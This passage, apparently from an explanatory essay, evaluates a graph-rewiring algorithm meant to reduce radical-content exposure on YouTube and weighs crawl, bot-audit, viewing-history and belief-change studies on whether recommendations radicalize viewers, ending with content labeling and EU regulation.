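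The statistics are hard to interpret too. Berjawi reports significant improvements over the 2022 algorithm on four of the six YouTube graphs after 50 rewirings. But the table gives only p-values, without showing which method was ahead, and Berjawi writes that the 2022 algorithm kept a lasting lead on two "mid-sized" graphs. If those are the graphs with ten recommendations per video, the smallest p-value, about 0.0005, comes from a graph where the 2022 algorithm was ahead. The table has no p-values against the 2022 algorithm for 100 rewirings, where the learned method is supposed to be strongest.

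Berjawi presents the method as suited to dynamic recommendation networks, but in these tests the graph changed only when the program rewired it. The labels were also still binary, so both limitations that Fabbri and colleagues had named remained. Berjawi cautions that the viewers were simulated and that real people might respond differently.

This seems to be the most recent direct test of the 2022 algorithm. *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (2026) cites both the 2022 paper and the Gamine paper, but applies rewiring to a different problem, fairness in PageRank, which measures each item's prominence in a network.

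## How the model fits the evidence on YouTube

People who say that YouTube radicalizes its viewers may mean any of three things:

- Its recommendations link radical videos to one another.
- Its recommendations cause people to watch more radical videos than they otherwise would.
- Watching those videos changes what people believe.

The recommendation graph represents only the links between videos, and the random walk assumes that viewers follow them. The model does not include viewers' beliefs. The evidence for the links is fairly good, but the evidence that viewers follow them, or that following them changes beliefs, is much weaker.

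### Links between radical videos

West and Horta Ribeiro collected the recommendations behind the 2022 paper's YouTube graphs between May and July 2019. Their crawler repeatedly visited 349 channels and their videos through connections in four countries, without logging in. It recorded the videos that YouTube suggested beside each video, and also the "related channels" that it suggested on each channel's page. The video suggestions led to these groups of channels (I.D.W. stands for the intellectual dark web):

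| Group of the video being watched | To I.D.W. | To alt-lite | To alt-right | To media | To other channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.D.W. | 19.0% | 1.6% | 0.03% | 3.0% | 76.4% |
| Alt-lite | 2.5% | 12.7% | 0.13% | 3.2% | 81.5% |
| Alt-right | 1.9% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 85.0% |
| Media | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 14.8% | 84.8% |

Among the labeled channels, each group linked mostly to itself, which is the homophily the model assumes. But more than three quarters of the suggestions led to channels outside the 349, and Fabbri and colleagues' graphs leave those channels out. If all the outside channels were neutral, a random viewer moving between groups at these rates would watch an average of only 1.1 to 1.3 videos from the three harmful groups before leaving them. Without the outside channels, the average rises to between 5.6 and 7.3. These are averages for whole groups, so they aren't directly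 comparable with a Z of several hundred, which describes the worst-placed video. Some of the outside channels were probably extremist too, but the graphs used to test the algorithm still lack most of the exits that YouTube offered in 2019.

West and Horta Ribeiro also simulated five-step walks from channel to channel. About one in 25 walks that started at an alt-lite channel and followed related-channel suggestions came across an alt-right channel. Video recommendations, the only kind the 2022 paper models, hardly ever led to one.

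Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) used a similar crawl in *Algorithmic Extremism* and concluded that YouTube's algorithm steers people away from extremism. They sorted 816 political channels into groups and estimated how often viewers saw recommendations from one group to another. The net flow ran towards mainstream outlets, including Fox News, while white-nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations. Both crawls found very few video recommendations pointing to the far right from outside it, so their results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them.

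Ledwich and Zaitsev's crawler had no viewing history, so it received the recommendations that YouTube gives an anonymous visitor. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, objected that the results apply only to new users, because YouTube's engineers have described using watch histories to choose recommendations. The 2020 audit has the same limitation, which West and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge.

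The date of the crawls also matters because the 2022 paper's data come from after YouTube changed its recommendations, and outsiders can't recreate the earlier algorithm. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would "begin reducing recommendations of borderline content", such as phony miracle cures and false claims about 9/11, as The Markup reported. YouTube later claimed that people spent much less time watching such material through recommendations.

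The best evidence on links comes from the recommendation lists that YouTube showed to real people. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded these lists with a browser extension that 1,181 Americans had agreed to install. Their "alternative" channels include the alt-lite, the intellectual dark web and men's rights activists, and their "extremist" channels include the alt-right. Of the recommendations shown beside alternative videos, 48% led to other alternative videos, and 41% of those beside extremist videos led to other extremist ones. All other videos, including mainstream news, made up about 97% of views, and the recommendations beside them very rarely led to alternative or extremist videos.

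So radical videos link heavily to one another, apparently more for people who watch them than for an anonymous crawler. When people followed a recommendation from an extremist video, it led to another extremist or alternative video 74% of the time. If that chance held at every click, the average run of such videos would be just under four, so runs are probably short on average.

### What people watch

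Comment histories show that some people move towards more extreme channels. West and Horta Ribeiro followed users who in 2017 had commented only on alt-lite or intellectual dark web videos. By 2018, about 12% of those they could still track had commented on at least one alt-right video, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. Around 40% of people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the two milder groups.

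Commenters are an unusual minority of viewers. Ledwich and Zaitsev pointed out that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments, and that people also comment to provoke or disagree. The objection about people's motives is weaker, since West and Horta Ribeiro read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticized the video. The bigger problem is that a comment doesn't show whether the person found the video through a recommendation, a search or a link from a friend.

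Chen and colleagues could see the page that people had visited just before each video. Between July and December 2020, 15% of their participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. About half of these views followed a visit to a site outside YouTube, though the share was above 40% for ordinary videos too. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 93% of alternative views and 85% of extremist views.

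The researchers then counted "rabbit hole" events, in which a participant followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel while not subscribed to any channel of that kind. These events made up 0.01% of all video visits, and 3% of participants had at least one. Chen and colleagues note that the count is a lower bound, and some susceptible people may have been radicalized before 2019.

This result doesn't directly concern the segregation score, although it is often cited against the whole idea of radicalization by algorithm. A rabbit hole event is an entry into radical content, while the score measures how long a viewer stays there. The count also excludes existing subscribers by definition, and they do most of the watching. The model is of little use for people who never enter, so its relevance depends on whether recommendations keep the existing audience watching.

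Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, came closest to testing that. They chose 125 viewing histories of real Americans, recorded from October 2021 to December 2022, including those of all the heaviest far-right viewers in their sample. For each history, four bots logged in to separate YouTube accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube would learn the same tastes for each account. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules: one always took the top sidebar recommendation, one picked at random from the top 30 sidebar recommendations, and one picked at random from the homepage.

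The bot that picked at random from the sidebar behaved like the model's viewer with equal click probabilities, except that YouTube updated its recommendations as the bot watched. On average, all three rule-following bots saw videos that were less partisan than those seen by the bot copying the person. The gap was small for centrists and large for heavy far-right viewers. In the team's regression, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation.

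Manoel Horta Ribeiro, the first author of the 2020 audit, also worked on this study. According to Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, he wrote that people who "randomly follow the algorithm" would probably watch less radical content than they usually do.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar only after the bots had watched 30 to 40 moderate videos, and a few were still on the homepage after 90. This supports the objection by Coupette and colleagues that the model shouldn't treat the first neutral video as an exit and stop counting there. It also shows that recommendation lists change with the viewer, which a fixed graph can't represent.

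The evidence from the bots is not conclusive. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between the person's viewing and the bots' as the person's own preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped form it. The heaviest far-right group also had only 17 histories, all from desktop computers. The study does show that YouTube's suggestions at the time were milder than what these people were already choosing.

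### Why random clicks mislead

Audits with bots that blindly follow recommendations often find a drift towards extreme content, but records of real viewers mostly show no such drift. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation based on a simulation of 600 users and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right. The extreme topics appealed strongly to only a few users, and the recommender suggested items that similar users had consumed.

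When users started with a far-right item and then chose at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users instead chose in proportion to how much they valued each item, they consumed less extreme content on average than they would have by choosing from the whole catalog. The recommender offered niche items, but most users did not choose them. The effect depends on how niche the content is, so it could equally happen with other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry.

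The simulation used one set of parameters and fixed preferences, and its authors describe it as something like an existence proof. It shows that the two kinds of evidence can both be right, but it can't rule out that recommendations gradually change people's tastes.

Suppose the list beside every radical video has four radical videos and one neutral one. A viewer who picks at random chooses the neutral video with probability 1/5, and so watches 5 radical videos on average before leaving, which is the segregation score. A viewer who values neutral videos ten times as much as radical ones leaves with probability 10/14 and watches 1.4 radical videos on average. An enthusiast who values radical videos ten times as much as neutral ones leaves with probability 1/41 and watches 41 on average.

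The random walk therefore overstates how long a casual visitor would stay and greatly understates how long an enthusiast would. It also overstates how much rewiring would help the enthusiast. The model's viewer has no way out until the neutral item is added, and then leaves after five videos, but the enthusiast mostly ignores the new link. Since enthusiasts do most of the viewing, a reduction in Z could be much larger than any fall in the time people spend on radical videos.

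### The remaining case for concern

Some audits that account for viewing history do find a problem, though audits with bots are hard to make realistic. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes an experiment with personalized accounts on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, which found that YouTube promoted extreme content. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2022 audit by Haroon and colleagues as also finding a drift when "sock puppets" (automated accounts posing as users) blindly followed recommendations. The Markup reported that a New York University team found no extremist rabbit holes for most users, but did find that recommendations pushed people into a narrower ideological range.

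Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In the data from Chen and colleagues, 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Even a large effect on people like these would be hard to detect in a study of this size, but a site with billions of users would have a great many of them. The heavy viewers in the study tended to have expressed hostile views of women in a survey two years earlier, so YouTube's 2020 recommendations can't have originally caused those views, though they may have sustained them.

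Static graphs leave out how an enthusiastic minority can alter what others see, and a newer experiment provides evidence of this mechanism. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues had hundreds of people choose news articles from ranked lists. Participants could click on an article and also highlight it, much like pressing a "like" button. In one condition, highlights counted heavily towards an article's rank and each political side had its own ranking. People with extreme views highlighted more, so their favorites rose, and people on the same side with more moderate views saw and clicked on them. Consumption became more extreme than under a neutral ranking. The experiment did not use YouTube or test whether anyone's opinions changed.

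Recent evidence from YouTube is mixed. An audit of YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos, found that the algorithm tended to move viewers of political videos towards ordinary entertainment, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025).

### Whether viewing changes beliefs

The largest direct test, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), consisted of four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. The researchers altered the recommendations to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes, then asked participants about their political views. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect in the short term.

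Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Experiments of that length are enough to cast doubt on the idea that a few slanted suggestions convert ordinary viewers, but they provide much less evidence about somebody who watches extremist videos every evening for a year. Shifts in political opinion also differ from the growing readiness for conflict in McCauley and Moskalenko's definition of radicalization.

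In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) measured something closer to that definition over a longer period. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, using questions adapted from Moskalenko and McCauley about supporting groups that break the law or turn to violence. They also had a year of YouTube histories. After excluding people with few recorded videos, they compared 52 participants who had become much more extreme with 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

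The group that became more extreme watched videos with 13% more grievance language and 7% more angry language. Its favorite channels used 40% more angry language in their videos than other channels. But 70% of these favorites were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, the sort of outlet Fabbri and colleagues would treat as a neutral exit.

The study can't show that the videos changed anyone's mind. Exposure to anger and grievance in the more extreme group fell over the year. To identify this group, the researchers asked each person about two issues and kept the larger change, a method that would produce an average shift towards extremism even if answers only fluctuated at random.

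Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether changes in what channels produced came before changes in what people watched. For the more extreme group, production predicted later viewing for three of six kinds of language, and for anger, viewing also predicted later production. They made 24 comparisons, and their table gives the result for each at the time lag with the lowest p-value, so some of the six significant results may be due to chance. The study did not examine recommendations.

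### Labels and the law

Fabbri and colleagues say that rewiring is not censorship, and they are right in the sense that it doesn't remove speech. Every video stays on the site, and people can still search for it, subscribe to its channel or follow a link from elsewhere. But rewiring does take away part of some channels' audiences, and somebody has to decide which channels those should be.

The intellectual dark web is a good test of that decision. In the 2020 audit, two of the researchers sorted the channels, watching at least five minutes of each. Their labels initially matched about 76% of the time, and they discussed the cases where they disagreed. The intellectual dark web list included Joe Rogan, Jordan Peterson and ReasonTV, the channel of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which also published Brown's article. Ledwich and Zaitsev instead put *Reason* among the libertarians and Rogan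 in a group of channels critical of social justice activism.

West and Horta Ribeiro counted only the alt-right as extreme and asked whether the two milder groups led people to it. The 2022 paper labels all three groups harmful, so its score does not distinguish radicalization from its reverse. A viewer who goes from Joe Rogan to a white nationalist has moved from one harmful video to another, and so has a viewer who goes the other way.

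Among people who had commented only on intellectual dark web videos in 2017, about 6% had commented on an alt-right video by 2018. That is close to the figure for media channels and half the figure for the alt-lite, which suggests that the intellectual dark web belongs nearer to the neutral group than to the alt-right. About half of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 also commented on videos from the milder groups, which gives some support to the broad label. But the alt-right audience is far smaller, so this overlap is weak evidence about the typical Rogan listener.

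The algorithm accepts any set of labels, so none of this is a reason to reject rewiring itself. YouTube's 2019 policy on borderline content required a similar judgment. A narrower label would be easier to defend, but it would cover only a small part of the content labeled harmful in the 2022 experiments.

The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves most such decisions to the platforms. They must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling, assess each year whether their systems create serious risks, for example to public debate or fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce those risks. Changing a recommender is one possible step, but the Act doesn't require rewiring or define which legal videos are harmful.

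In October 2024 the European Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok for details of how their recommenders work and what risks they amplify. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it did not settle what a platform must do about recommendations of extremist content.

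No platform is known to use the rewiring algorithm. Outside researchers can't change YouTube's recommendation lists, but they could put rewired lists on an imitation site like the one Liu and colleagues built. They could then see whether people who like radical videos ever click on the replacements.
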